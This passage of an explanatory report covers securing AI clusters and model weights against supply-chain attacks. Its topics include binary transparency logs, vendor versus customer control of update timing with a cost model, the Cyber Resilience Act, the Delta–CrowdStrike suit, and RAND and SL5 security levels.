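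The quieter attacks took far longer to come to light. The Notepad++ attack was disclosed about six months after the first malicious update that Kaspersky saw. Kaspersky discovered the ASUS attack in January 2019, at least six months after it began. A theft of weights would probably resemble these attacks more than the LiteLLM one, because the thief would want to stay hidden until the copying finished.

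### Catching a file made for one customer

Attackers can select their targets by sending everyone the same file with a list of targets inside, as in the ASUS attack, or by sending a special file only to the machines they want, as with Notepad++. A special file is harder for outsiders to find because they never receive a copy.

A public log of releases could expose it. The idea, often called binary transparency, works like this:

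1. The vendor adds a hash of every file it releases to a log that anyone can read and nobody can change without others noticing.
2. Before a machine installs a file, it checks that the file's hash is in the log.
3. The vendor and outside observers watch the log for entries that the vendor cannot explain.

Machines will reject the special file unless the attacker adds it to the log, where everyone can see that an extra release exists, even if they can't tell what it does.

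Such logs usually combine the hashes in pairs, then keep combining the results in pairs until a single root hash remains. Changing any entry changes the root. A machine needs only about 20 hashes to confirm that a file is among a million entries, because 2²⁰ is about a million.

The operator of the log could still cheat by showing one customer a different version of it. *Software Distribution Transparency and Auditability* (2017), which designs a log for a popular Linux package manager, proposes that separate logs record each other's roots, so a false version would conflict with the other logs. The design also makes the source code of every installed program available for auditing. A test on two years of real updates found numerous anomalies, including missing source code.

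Some designs detect a false log only afterwards, when machines compare what each has seen. *Contour* (2017) points out that a malicious update could turn off this comparison, and that an attacker who controls the machine's network connection could block it. Its design uses the Bitcoin blockchain, a public record that is very hard to alter, so a machine can check a file before installing it.

A log would have done little against the ASUS or SolarWinds attacks if the vendor had logged the bad file as a normal release. Comparing independent builds would have been more useful for SolarWinds, because the source code was clean and rebuilding the program on an uncompromised system would have produced a different file. SolarWinds has since started building its software in three separate environments and comparing the results.

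Logs could also cover content updates. A security vendor could publish the hash of each channel file without revealing its detection rules, and customers could confirm that they had all received the same file. This kind of log can't cover a remote service or a management command, because neither involves a released file.

### Orders from governments

A government might get the same access by ordering the vendor to change its product. In two disputes, governments have tried to make Apple do this.

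In February 2016 a US court ordered Apple to help the FBI open an iPhone used by one of the attackers in the San Bernardino, California, mass shooting. Apple would have had to write and sign a version of its operating system for that one phone, without the usual limits on guessing the passcode. Apple refused, and the government dropped the case in March after another party unlocked the phone, so the courts never settled whether the government could force Apple to write such software. The order resembled a targeted update, except that the FBI already had the phone and didn't need Apple to send anything to an unsuspecting user.

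The British case concerned stored data. Apple's Advanced Data Protection keeps the encryption keys for a user's cloud backups on the user's own devices, so Apple cannot read the backups. The Record reports that in January 2025 the UK issued a secret order, called a Technical Capability Notice, requiring Apple to keep the ability to read these backups. Apple withdrew the feature in the UK instead of building a backdoor, according to EFF (2025), a digital rights group.

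The first legal challenge ended without restoring the feature, according to Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor*. The government reportedly issued a narrower notice covering only UK users in the second half of 2025, and Apple filed a complaint against it in July 2026, according to CyberInsider, which cites the Financial Times.

The two cases are evidence that governments want vendors to change their products and that a large vendor may resist, though a smaller one might not. Neither case shows a vendor secretly sending an altered update to a customer. The public record is also incomplete, because companies that receive a UK notice are not allowed to disclose it, according to Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge*. The public learned of Apple's order through a leak.

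An operator of an AI cluster has more reason to worry about who holds its keys. If a cloud provider stores both the encrypted weights and the key, a government may be able to obtain both without any update. If only the operator holds the key, the provider would have to alter software that runs where the weights are decrypted. A release log would make it harder to secretly alter one customer's software, but the vendor could still comply with a government demand by sending every customer a file that acts only on chosen machines.

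### Recent attacks on AI companies

The closest public cases at AI companies involve poisoned open-source packages, which companies download themselves and can pin. In April 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an infected update to a programming library called Axios had affected the system that certifies its Mac apps. *OpenAI flags software supply chain scare* (2026), from the news site also called Axios, notes that access to this system could have let hackers make fake apps that devices would accept as OpenAI's. OpenAI found no evidence that hackers had compromised its intellectual property.

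A month later, malware spread through packages of TanStack, another open-source project, and reached OpenAI and the French AI company Mistral. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) again reports no evidence that the attackers compromised production systems or intellectual property. This does not rule out theft, because copying a file leaves the original in place.

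Mistral seems to have lost more. Mistral AI's *TanStack supply chain attack affecting Mistral SDK packages* traces the incident to one developer's device and reports no effect on the company's infrastructure. But Mistral confirmed that the attackers had compromised a code management system, according to TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online*. The attackers offered what they described as 5 gigabytes of internal source code, some of it for training models, for up to $25,000. Mistral said the attackers had not reached its research environments. They advertised code, not weights, and 5 gigabytes could hold at most 2.5 billion parameters at 2 bytes each.

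## Should the vendor or the customer decide when an update lands?

An operator that delays an update has more time to hear about faults and tampered files, but any security hole the update fixes stays open longer. Vendors tend to argue for speed and customers for caution, and both can cite real failures to support their position.

### The case for vendor control

Many customers patch slowly when they control the timing. CISA keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers have already used. According to CyberScoop, a Verizon study of more than 13,000 organisations found that they fully fixed only 26% of the catalogue's critical flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43.

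These figures don't distinguish between an operator that tests a patch for three days and one that never gets round to installing it. If updates installed automatically by default, organisations without time to patch would be safer, and those that run their own tests could still turn automatic installation off.

Vendors also argue that protection against a new attack loses value within hours. When attackers used published exploit code (a working demonstration of an attack) in the first half of 2026, they began using it within 48 hours in 88% of cases, according to SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike finds AI systems under direct attack as exploit windows shrink* (2026). Attackers also moved quickly on React2Shell, the flaw Cloudflare was hurrying to block when it caused its outage of 5 December 2025. React's developers disclosed the flaw and released patches on 3 December, exploit code appeared the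 next day, and two groups linked to China were attacking within 24 hours.

The 88% figure covers only flaws that attackers exploited, and it comes from a company that sells fast protection. Even if the figure is right, it is a reason not to wait for days, and a vendor can still test a file on a few machines for an hour first.

The third argument is that an unpatched machine endangers other people. NotPetya spread between machines, so one company's slow patching could harm another. The argument applies much more to a server on the open internet than to a training node that contacts a few internal addresses. Bad updates can also harm outsiders, as one did when it stranded airline passengers in July 2024.

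Delaying updates to a security agent's own code can leave vulnerabilities in the agent unpatched. *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) lists security tools among the products that attackers exploited faster than most in the first half of 2026.

### The case for customer control

A vendor cannot test every combination of software and hardware that its customers run. Falcon crashed some Linux machines only after their operators installed a particular kernel, and one NVIDIA driver won't start on GPUs with old firmware. The vendor also doesn't know that a customer's training run ends on 17 March, or that a restart on the 16th would be much more disruptive than one on the 18th.

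The usual argument for letting the vendor decide is that most customers have no test machines and nobody to watch them, while a large vendor receives crash reports from millions of computers. With those reports, the vendor will nearly always find common faults first. But they don't help with a fault that depends on one operator's unusual setup, because no other customer will trigger it.

Simultaneous updates also make customers fail together. If a bad file reaches a hospital, its backup supplier and the local ambulance service in the same hour, none of them can help the others. Vendors can prevent most of this by releasing updates in stages, even if customers have no control over the timing, and Microsoft now requires Windows security vendors to do so. But all of one operator's machines can still be in the same stage.

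A reasonable compromise is to install updates on the vendor's schedule by default, but let operators that do their own testing delay them for a time. How long they should wait depends on the update.

### How long is it worth waiting?

Waiting t hours is better than installing at once if:

p × L × S(t) > h × t × C

Here p is the chance that the update is bad, and L is the loss if it reaches the operator's machines. S(t) is the share of bad updates that other customers expose within t hours, early enough for the operator to avoid them. h is the chance per hour of an attack that the update would have stopped, and C is the loss from that attack.

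Suppose a security agent receives three threat-data updates a day and one in 10,000 crashes the cluster, costing $10 million. That would mean a crash about every nine years. Suppose also that each hour of delay to an update adds a one-in-a-million chance of an attack costing $100 million. For a Kubernetes control-plane upgrade, suppose the chance of serious trouble is one in 100, the loss is $5 million, and each hour of delay adds only a one-in-10-million chance of an attack, because the control plane is reachable only from a private network.

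| Update | Wait | S(t), assumed | Expected loss avoided | Expected cost of waiting | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat data | 1 hour | 60% | $600 | $100 | $500 |
| Threat data | 4 hours | 80% | $800 | $400 | $400 |
| Threat data | 24 hours | 90% | $900 | $2,400 | −$1,500 |
| Control plane | 1 day | 30% | $15,000 | $240 | $14,760 |
| Control plane | 7 days | 60% | $30,000 | $1,680 | $28,320 |
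| Control plane | 30 days | 80% | $40,000 | $7,200 | $32,800 |
| Control plane | 90 days | 85% | $42,500 | $21,600 | $20,900 |

On these assumptions, the operator should hold threat data for about an hour and the control-plane upgrade for about a month. The inequality only compares waiting with not waiting. To get the largest net gain, the operator should wait until another hour would expose too few further faults to outweigh the added risk of attack.

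S(t) can never exceed 100%, so a wait longer than pL / (hC) is never worthwhile. That limit is 10 hours for the threat data and 5,000 hours, or about 208 days, for the control plane. The inputs are guesses, and the limits change in proportion to them. If an attack could cost $1 billion, which may be realistic for the weights of a leading model, the limits fall to one hour and about 21 days.

The chance of attack can also jump when the vendor publishes a patch, because attackers compare the old and new versions to find the hole. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that the company's researchers see hackers getting better at using AI for this. Suppose the control-plane upgrade closes a hole that attackers are already using, and the hourly chance of an attack rises to 1 in 10,000. The longest wait that could be worthwhile then drops from 208 days to 5 hours. An operator can sometimes wait longer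 by blocking the vulnerable interface at a firewall, which lowers h without changing the software.

The model also leaves out faults that stay hidden for months, like the one behind the Microsoft 365 outage.

### What happens if everyone waits

An operator that delays an update relies on other customers to install it first and suffer its faults. This is a free-rider problem. Each customer gains by waiting, but if they all wait, nobody exposes the faults and S(t) falls.

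Suppose a fault crashes one machine in 100,000 each hour, and a single crash is enough for the vendor to find it and warn everyone. If n machines install the update immediately, the share of such faults exposed by hour t is:

S(t) = 1 − e^(−n × t / 100,000)

| Machines that install immediately | Share of faults exposed by hour 24 |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | Almost 100% |
| 10,000 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 21% |
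| 0 | 0% |

In the last row, every customer waits a day, learns nothing and installs the update at the same moment. The wait only postpones the crash and leaves the security hole open for another 24 hours.

Customers' own interests should keep matters from going quite that far. A four-hour wait for threat data costs $400 in the earlier example, so waiting is worthwhile only if S(4) is above 40%. For this fault, that requires about 12,800 machines elsewhere to install the update immediately. If fewer do, operators are better off installing immediately, and some will. But early installers still take a risk that benefits everyone else, without being paid for it.

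Vendors and customers can share that risk in several ways. The vendor can run the update on its own machines first. It can offer a discount to early-access customers, or pick machines at random for each release, as Ubuntu does. Cloudflare sends some updates to free customers first, so testing updates is part of what those customers give in return for the service. An operator that puts 2% of its machines in early access contributes a little to the testing, and also gets the only test that can reveal faults specific to its cluster.

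### More flaws and faster attacks in 2026

The pressure to shorten these waits has grown sharply this year. By 13 November, VulnCheck, a company that tracks attacks, had counted 100,222 entries for 2026 in CVE, a catalogue of publicly disclosed flaws. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites another tracker's count of 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025.

For operators, this growth means larger bundles of patches. In July, Oracle fixed 1,449 flaws, up from 309 in July 2025, and Microsoft fixed a record 622, according to The Next Web's *AI is finding twice as many software flaws. Almost none get exploited* (2026). CrowdStrike counted 415 fixed flaws in Microsoft's August release, 972 in September's and 1,413 in October's. A larger bundle has more chances to break something, and operators usually can't install only the fixes they need.

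AI is probably the main reason for the increase. Microsoft credited it for the July record, and Josh Bressers of VulnCheck says AI-assisted searching drives most of the increase. The exact share is unknown because catalogue entries don't record how someone found a flaw (Lichtenberg, 2026, *‘This, I’m sorry to say, is just the opening chapter’*). VulnCheck traces only 442 of this year's entries, about 0.5%, to Anthropic, whose Project Glasswing gives selected organisations an AI model to find holes in their software. Many of the others come from vendors that search their own code.

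Attacks have grown much more slowly than disclosures. Garrity found that new entries rose 45% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, while the number of flaws newly known to be exploited rose 10%. Google's count is less reassuring, with 141 exploited flaws among those disclosed between January and August, already more than the 127 in all of 2025.

Several companies find that attackers are also getting faster, but they measure different things. Rapid7 (2026) times how long a flaw takes to enter CISA's catalogue, and Carrier Management (2026) quotes an average from the security firm Recorded Future.

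| Source | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garrity | Median time from publication to known exploitation | 120 days (2025) | 80 days (first half of 2026) |
| Rapid7 | Median time from publication to CISA's catalogue | 8.5 days | 5 days |
| Carrier Management | Average time for attackers to exploit a flaw | 72 hours (2025) | 24 hours (2026) |

The last row's case for installing a patch within a day applies to few patches. Attackers exploit only about 1.4% of published flaws, by VulnCheck's count. Of the flaws newly known to be exploited in early 2026, attackers had used 23% on or before the day they were published. The value of h is therefore close to zero for most patches and very high for a few, so a single delay setting for all of them is a poor policy.

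US government policy now follows this logic. On 10 June, CISA (2026) ordered federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and defer the rest. The agency ranks each flaw by four criteria: whether the affected machine is publicly exposed, whether attackers already use the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much control it gives them. According to CyberScoop, agencies have three days to fix a flaw that meets all four criteria and must check whether anyone has already broken in.

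The deadlines take effect on 7 December 2026. FedRAMP, which certifies cloud services for US government use, makes matching rules mandatory for cloud providers from the same day and will revoke the certification of services that still don't follow them after 7 March 2027 (FedRAMP, 2026). Providers may block an attack in another way instead of patching immediately, but those that run the same systems for government and commercial customers now have a strong reason to patch quickly, whatever their commercial customers would prefer.

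### What caused the November outages

A run of outages in November 2026 revived the fear that hurried fixes break things. *Tech outages are "gentle" compared to what could come* (Backus, 2026) lists eight organisations and services with reported problems between 12 and 17 November. Jay Clayton, the US Director of National Intelligence, told Congress that the failures were separate, linked to maintenance and technical changes, and not coordinated by an attacker.

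"Maintenance and technical changes" covers much more than software updates, as six of that week's outages show.

| Date | System | Cause given | Did an update cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Microsoft 365 | A defect in a July update | Yes, according to Microsoft's detailed reports |
| 13 November | US air traffic control | Work to replace copper wires with fibre flooded the network with data | No, this was work on cables |
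| 16 November | Chase bank | A "software bug" | Not established |
| 16 November | United Airlines | "Technical problems" | Not established |
| 17 November | Apple's iCloud and other services | An internal update | Yes, according to a brief statement from Apple |
| 17 November | The National Security Agency's classified network | A fault during routine maintenance | Not established |

Only two of the six incidents are confirmed to have been caused by an update, and nobody has shown that either update was a rushed security patch. Microsoft released its July fix over several weeks, and Apple hasn't explained what its update was for. The flight stoppage, the most disruptive of the six on the ground, began with cabling.

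Officials and executives have nevertheless given rushed patching as the general explanation. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said that companies now patch so fast that they have less time to test, which raises the risk of failure, particularly on old systems. He still urged people to install security updates promptly, according to Silverman's *Microsoft President Warns of More Tech Outages in Coming Months* (2026). Smith's explanation is plausible, but it also suits Microsoft, whose own update had just caused a day-long outage. Vasant Dhar, a professor of data science at New York University, told ABC News that no one had fully explained anything (*US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities*, 2026).

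The November outages are a reason for operators to test every kind of change, including cabling, but they are weak evidence for delaying security patches.

### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union has written a version of the compromise between vendor and customer into law in the Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847. The Act covers hardware and software sold in the EU that can connect to a device or network. As adopted, it has required manufacturers since 11 September 2026 to report actively exploited flaws, with a first warning due within 24 hours. Most of its other duties apply from 11 December 2027. Those duties cover products already on the market by that date only if the manufacturer substantially modifies them later.

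The Act requires manufacturers to make it possible to fix flaws through security updates. Where applicable, these updates must install automatically by default, but manufacturers must notify users, give them a clear and easy way to opt out, and let them postpone updates temporarily. Manufacturers must also supply security updates separately from new features where technically feasible, so an operator could fix a flaw without taking a new feature that might disrupt its jobs.

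CrowdStrike's customers lacked this kind of control in 2024, and the Act may give much less of it to a cluster operator than to the owner of a phone. Its preamble says that the automatic-update requirement does not apply to products intended for professional networks, where users would not reasonably expect such updates and an update could interfere with operations. The lawmakers evidently assumed that professionals install their own updates, and they did not address vendors that update professional machines automatically anyway. Since the opt-out and postponement rules are attached to automatic updates, such a vendor could argue that those rules don't apply either.

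The Act has other gaps. The requirement concerns updates that fix flaws in the product itself, so it probably doesn't cover a file of new attack patterns like Channel File 291. A managed Kubernetes service is generally outside the Act, which covers remote processing only where a product needs it to work and the product's manufacturer is responsible for that processing. Under certain conditions, a software maker may also fix only the latest version if customers can move to it free of charge. An operator that has pinned an older version could then have to give up the pin to be entitled to a fix.

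### Delta's suit against CrowdStrike

An American court may decide the more basic question of whether a customer that installed CrowdStrike's agent agreed to every change the agent would later make.

Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights after the July 2024 CrowdStrike crash and puts its losses at more than $500 million, according to ch-aviation (2025). It sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia state court on 25 October 2024. The complaint included claims of breach of contract, gross negligence, fraud and computer trespass, according to CrowdStrike's *Commitments and Contingencies*.

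Delta's trespass claim bears most directly on who controls updates. Delta alleges that CrowdStrike changed Delta's computers without its knowledge or consent, through what it calls an unauthorised backdoor. The day after the crash, CrowdStrike wrote that such content updates were a normal part of how the sensor operates and that Falcon had worked this way from the start. If Delta wins on this point, vendors will probably write much more explicit permission for updates into their contracts. Customers with bargaining power could then ask for limits on that permission.

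On 16 May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe let Delta's gross negligence and trespass claims go ahead, along with part of its fraud claim. The ruling, as quoted in AirlineGeeks' *Judge Says Delta Can Sue Company Linked to 2024 Computer Outage*, refers to Delta's allegation that a test on one computer would have revealed the error. CrowdStrike's technical analysis makes that allegation credible. At this stage, though, a court assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a claim, so the judge did not find that CrowdStrike had been grossly negligent.

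News reports disagree about which side the ruling favored. KSL's *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* says Delta can pursue much of its lawsuit, while Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* presents the ruling as a defeat for Delta. The judge threw out the fraud claim for statements made before the companies signed their contract on 30 June 2022, and Delta had already withdrawn its product-liability and unfair-practices claims. Both descriptions can be fair, because Delta kept its main ways to prove fault but may recover little money even if it wins.

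CrowdStrike's main defence is that it owes little. In August 2024 its lawyer, Michael Carlinsky, put its liability at less than $10 million, according to Fortune's *Delta and CrowdStrike clash over $500 million outage blame* (2024), which is less than 2% of what Delta claims to have lost. The company relies on a limit in the contract and on Georgia law. After the ruling, Carlinsky was still confident that any liability would be negligible, according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* (2025). The gross negligence claim matters because courts in many US states refuse to enforce a limit on liability for gross negligence.

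CrowdStrike's accounts still listed the case after August 2025, and no report of a verdict or settlement has turned up since.

### What contracts leave to the customer

Delta's position is common among customers of security vendors. Ilia Kolochenko, a lawyer and the head of the security company ImmuniWeb, told Security Management that most security vendors' contracts exclude or cap such damages, so a customer could win in court and collect only a nominal sum.

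Contracts commonly cap a vendor's liability at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. Suppose an operator pays $300,000 a year for a security agent, and a faulty update idles a $50,000-an-hour cluster for 33 hours. The idle time alone costs $1.65 million, so the cap would cover at most 18% of it. The cap is low because the agent costs much less than the machines it can stop. A cap based on a cloud provider's fees is much higher, because the customer pays the provider for the whole cluster.

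Cloud contracts usually compensate for downtime with service credits, which reduce a later bill. The customer often has to apply for these credits, and they don't cover missed deadlines or lost sales. Many agreements also don't count planned maintenance as downtime, so a customer may get no credit for a host restart it could not refuse.

The operator remains answerable to its own customers. In June 2025, a federal court dismissed a class action by airline passengers against CrowdStrike because federal law blocks state-law claims related to airline services (CrowdStrike, 2025). *Delta Customers Get Green Light For Tweaked IT Outage Suit* (Caulder, 2026) reports that a January 2026 ruling let passengers pursue some of their claims against Delta.

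Insurance may not cover a customer's losses from a faulty update either. United Airlines' insurer has refused to pay for the airline's losses from the CrowdStrike outage, arguing that third parties had already compensated the airline in full, according to Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*.

A large operator can ask for a higher cap, but terms that prevent the damage are probably worth more to it. It could ask the vendor to stage every kind of update, including content updates, and to wait a minimum number of hours between rings. It could also ask for the right to delay any update by a fixed time, for continued access to earlier versions, and for a higher cap if the vendor skips its own staging. A small operator will usually have to accept the standard terms, so it should check which delay settings the product has before buying it.

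## Which parts of an AI cluster does its operator control?

Few contracts let a customer delay or refuse an update, so an operator's control depends mostly on who runs each part of its cluster. An operator that owns its machines and runs its own software can hold back almost every update except some from its security vendor. An operator that rents cloud machines and managed services controls its accelerator driver, machine-learning libraries and model code. It has fairly good control of its operating system and little control of the rest.

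### A reference cluster

Suppose an operator has 1,000 servers with eight GPUs each. It uses 900 servers to train a model with 1 trillion parameters and the other 100 to serve an earlier model to users.

*AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a NIST draft (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), divides an AI data center into four zones. The computing zone contains the GPU servers, and the storage zone holds the training data and checkpoints. Researchers' logins and users' requests both come in through the access zone. The management zone schedules jobs, monitors the machines and connects to the management chip in each server.

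Eleven layers of this cluster can receive updates. The lowest is facility equipment, meaning the controllers for power and cooling. Machine-learning libraries such as PyTorch are near the top and supply ready-made parts for building and training models. The operator writes the model code.

The operator could set up the cluster in three ways:

- It owns the building and the servers, and runs its own Kubernetes, storage, login system and key server.
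- It rents bare metal servers in a cloud provider's building and runs the same software on them.
- It rents GPU virtual machines and uses the provider's managed Kubernetes, storage, login and key services.

In each case it also installs a commercial security agent.

Each entry in the table has four letters, which show whether the operator can see a change beforehand, delay it, refuse it and reverse it, in that order. Y means yes, P partly and N no. The first letter is Y if the operator can test the new version before its production machines run it, and P if it gets only a notice or an incomplete test. The letters are judgements based on vendors' published rules in late 2026, and a large customer might negotiate better terms.

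| Layer | Owned and self-run | Rented bare metal | Cloud with managed services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facility equipment | Y Y Y P | P N N N | P N N N |
| Firmware | Y Y Y P | P P N N | P P N N |
| Host software | Y Y Y Y | Y Y Y Y | P P N N |
| Operating system | Y Y Y Y | Y Y Y Y | Y Y P P |
| Accelerator driver | Y Y Y Y | Y Y Y Y | Y Y Y Y |
| Security agent | P P P P | P P P P | P P P P |
| Kubernetes | Y Y Y Y | Y Y Y Y | P P N P |
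| Storage | Y Y Y P | Y Y Y P | N N N N |
| Login and key management | Y Y Y P | P P P P | N N N N |
| Machine-learning libraries | Y Y Y Y | Y Y Y Y | Y Y Y Y |
| Model code | Y Y Y Y | Y Y Y Y | Y Y Y Y |

The owner has a Y in 36 of its 44 entries, the bare metal customer in 27 and the cloud customer in 14. These totals are a poor measure of safety because a fault in one privileged layer can stop the whole training job.

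### Entries that are open to argument

**Facility equipment.** The owner's marks assume that its power and cooling controllers have no connection to their makers. If a controller takes updates from its maker's cloud service, the owner may have no more control over them than a tenant does. This layer has had less attention than the others. Guo and Tomlinson leave it to a separate NIST project, although they note that an attack on power or cooling could shut a data center down. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* warns that AI data centers depend on some components made in China and recommends that governments map those dependencies. An operator could do the same for its own site by listing every controller and who can change its software.

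**Firmware.** The owner gets only a P for reversal because rollback protection can block older versions. The tenant's marks are lower because a tenant who could veto a firmware fix might leave the next tenant exposed to the vulnerability. That argument is weaker when one customer leases the same servers for years. The provider could then agree to leave the firmware unchanged during a training run and check every server at the end of the lease.

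**Host software.** On bare metal, the marks apply to a hypervisor that the operator can choose to install. The cloud customer's marks average two very different cases. Google gives long notice before it stops some GPU machines, while AWS documents no notice for its live updates.

**Operating system.** Cloud customers can usually test a new node image before deploying it. Whether they can refuse it depends on the service. GKE upgrades nodes when support ends, while EKS does not force upgrades on ordinary nodes.

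**Security agent.** The agent takes its instructions from the security vendor no matter who owns the server, so all three columns are the same. A test group can warn the operator of bad content, but not of direct commands or changes to models in the vendor's cloud.

**Storage.** A change of data format can block a rollback, so even the owner gets a P for reversal. Cloud customers get four Ns. Large AI clusters rely heavily on object storage, which Guo and Tomlinson describe as supporting only two basic operations, PUT and GET. Because the interface is so simple, the provider can replace all the software behind it without customers having to change anything, which benefits them unless a change goes wrong.

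A bare metal customer can run its own login system for the cluster. But the provider's account system still controls who can stop, reinstall or give up the servers, and the customer cannot stage changes to that system.

**Machine-learning libraries.** The operator can copy these packages to its own server, test them and pin them, but it can't realistically read all the code. In December 2022, attackers targeted PyTorch through a malicious package called torchtriton, which PyTorch depended on. The four Ys show that the operator controls when a library changes, but it could still miss a malicious change.

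### Formal and usable control

An operator has formal control of an update if a setting or a contract lets it refuse the update. It has usable control if it can also test the update properly and keep operating after refusing it.

The accelerator driver on a cloud machine gets four Ys, but the customer can choose only among drivers that work with the provider's GPU firmware.

Even an owner can lose usable control of a cluster when refusing one update blocks updates to the software that depends on it. Suppose an owner rejects a GPU firmware update because it can't be undone. If the next driver requires that firmware, the next release of a machine-learning library requires that driver, and the researchers' new model requires that release, the owner can't train the model without installing the firmware, even though nobody has forced the update on it.

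Replacement parts also limit how long an owner can keep every server on old firmware. Guo and Tomlinson report that hardware in very large AI data centers fails daily and sometimes hourly. Suppose 5% of the 1,000 servers, or 50, need a new GPU board each year, and new boards arrive with firmware that the owner cannot roll back to the old version. An owner with 30 spare boards on the old version will use them up in about seven months. After that, it has to run two firmware versions or update everything.

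Testing costs money too. If a GPU costs $2 an hour, a permanent canary of ten servers costs about $1.4 million a year. The full cluster costs $16,000 an hour, so the canary pays for itself if it prevents about 88 hours of downtime a year, or fewer if the canary servers also do useful work. An operator can't test everything this way. For example, a site with a single cooling plant can't try a new controller version on a small part of it first.

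Stopping a job to deal with a suspect update also means losing expensive computing time. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* notes that this loss complicates decisions about containing an incident and recovering from it. An operator with the right to halt the cluster may therefore hesitate to do so.

Vendors' support terms can restrict update choices that the settings allow. CrowdStrike's warranty terms, for example, recommend staying within two versions of the latest sensor. An operator keeps more control if it holds the source code, build scripts and tests for its most important components, because it can then maintain them after the vendor stops. This is realistic for Kubernetes but much less so for GPU firmware.

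### Where developers train and serve their models

Several leading developers rent much of their computing power. In October 2025, Anthropic announced that it would use up to 1 million of Google's TPU chips, and described Amazon as its primary training partner. The next month, OpenAI and Amazon announced a seven-year, $38 billion agreement for computing on AWS. Google, by contrast, designs its own TPUs. Microsoft connects its own data centers with dedicated fibre so that several sites can train one model.

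Announcements like these cover capacity and money and don't establish who approves a firmware update. It is still a fairly safe inference that a developer training on another company's cloud doesn't run the facility equipment, the firmware or the host software. How much the developer can influence them is much less certain. A customer that fills whole buildings could ask for a say in maintenance dates, which no ordinary customer would get.

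A company that builds its own chips and data centers can decide all of this internally. Its AI researchers may still have no veto, because a separate infrastructure team decides when the hosts change, but the researchers can appeal to the management that both teams share.

### What RAND asks about updates and suppliers

The best-known guide to protecting weights is *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the research organisation RAND (2024). It defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the attackers that each should stop, and lists measures for each. RAND drew the measures from interviews with about 30 experts and offers them as benchmarks, not as a formal standard.

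| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Updates | Suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Install fairly often | Check the reputation of important software |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Install security updates on production systems within, for example, 21 days | Review each vendor's security |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Install critical ones within, for example, 7 days | Require security equal to the developer's own from suppliers that could reach sensitive material |
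| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | Wait at least 24 hours before changing code that gives access to the weights | Review applications thoroughly and audit the source code of hardware |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | No new deadline | Use software built in-house or by an extremely reliable source |

Each security level includes the measures of the levels below it, so an operator at SL4 should review new software thoroughly and still install critical fixes within about a week. These two demands are hard to meet together, and the monthly bundles of fixes that vendors released in late 2026 make it harder. An operator could make it easier by running less software, which RAND also recommends.

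RAND's deadlines also apply to firmware. A cloud customer can't install firmware on its hosts, so it can meet this part of SL2 only if its provider installs updates in time.

At SL3, RAND advises operators to keep a protected reference copy of all software that matters to the weights' security, and to compare running machines with it frequently. A mismatch could indicate a break-in. A security agent whose content changes several times a day would cause a mismatch after every release. The operator could exclude the content files, but the comparison would then miss any tampering with them. Alternatively, it could pin the files and update the reference copy each time it accepts a new version.

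RAND's advice on security vendors is not entirely consistent. At SL3, it bars all third-party services from accessing the weights. At SL4, it suggests checking all devices with access for signs of compromise, and names CrowdStrike among the companies that could do it. RAND wrote this before the July 2024 outage. These checks don't require leaving a self-updating agent in the kernel, but a reader who installed the agent would let an outside vendor run privileged software on devices with access to the weights.

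A limit on outgoing data would make many commercial agents impractical at SL4 anyway. RAND suggests that everything leaving the protected machines in a year should add up to no more than about 5% of the size of the weights. It also advises assuming 4 bits per parameter, because compressed copies of a model still perform well. For the reference cluster, the calculation is:

1 trillion parameters × 0.5 bytes × 5% = 25 GB a year

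That is about 68 kilobytes per server per day if the limit covers all 1,000 servers. An agent that constantly reports activity to its vendor would need far more. Updates could still come in, because the limit covers only outgoing data. Some of the experts RAND interviewed considered such limits extremely useful, while others thought they were ineffective and would seriously harm legitimate work.

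The upper levels are hard to meet with ordinary cloud services. At SL3, RAND wants weights kept on machines that the developer doesn't share with other organisations. At SL4, it wants them in a physically separate setup, in at least a separate room. RAND suspects that standard cloud services can't provide this, although a more specialised service might. The cloud column of the table therefore fits SL2 best. A bare metal customer could reach SL3 if its provider met the same standards.

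In *Security*, an undated talk on the site of the research group FAR.AI, the leader of an SL5 task force estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, and that a few might have been starting on SL4. This is one informed person's guess, since developers don't publish their levels.

### Security Level 5 in 2025 and 2026

RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit project, began work in March 2025 to make it achievable by 2028 or 2029. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, more than 50 people take part, including decision-makers at AI developers, data-center operators and chip makers. The group published preliminary recommendations in November 2025 and the first draft of a standard in March 2026.

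That draft, by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, covers only measures that take years to prepare. It would cut the developer's network off from all outside networks. Inside it, isolated areas called weight enclaves would hold the most sensitive models. An update would reach an enclave in roughly this way:

1. Staff bring the software into a staging area that is physically separate from the internal systems.
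2. They screen it there for malicious content.
3. They test it against the kinds of attack a state might attempt.
4. Someone with the right key signs the approved version.
5. Machines in the enclave run it, and refuse to run anything that is not on the approved list.

No vendor could push a change into such a network. The operator could delay or refuse updates to any software in the enclave, including the security agent. The network would be less convenient for researchers, because they couldn't write and run code interactively there.

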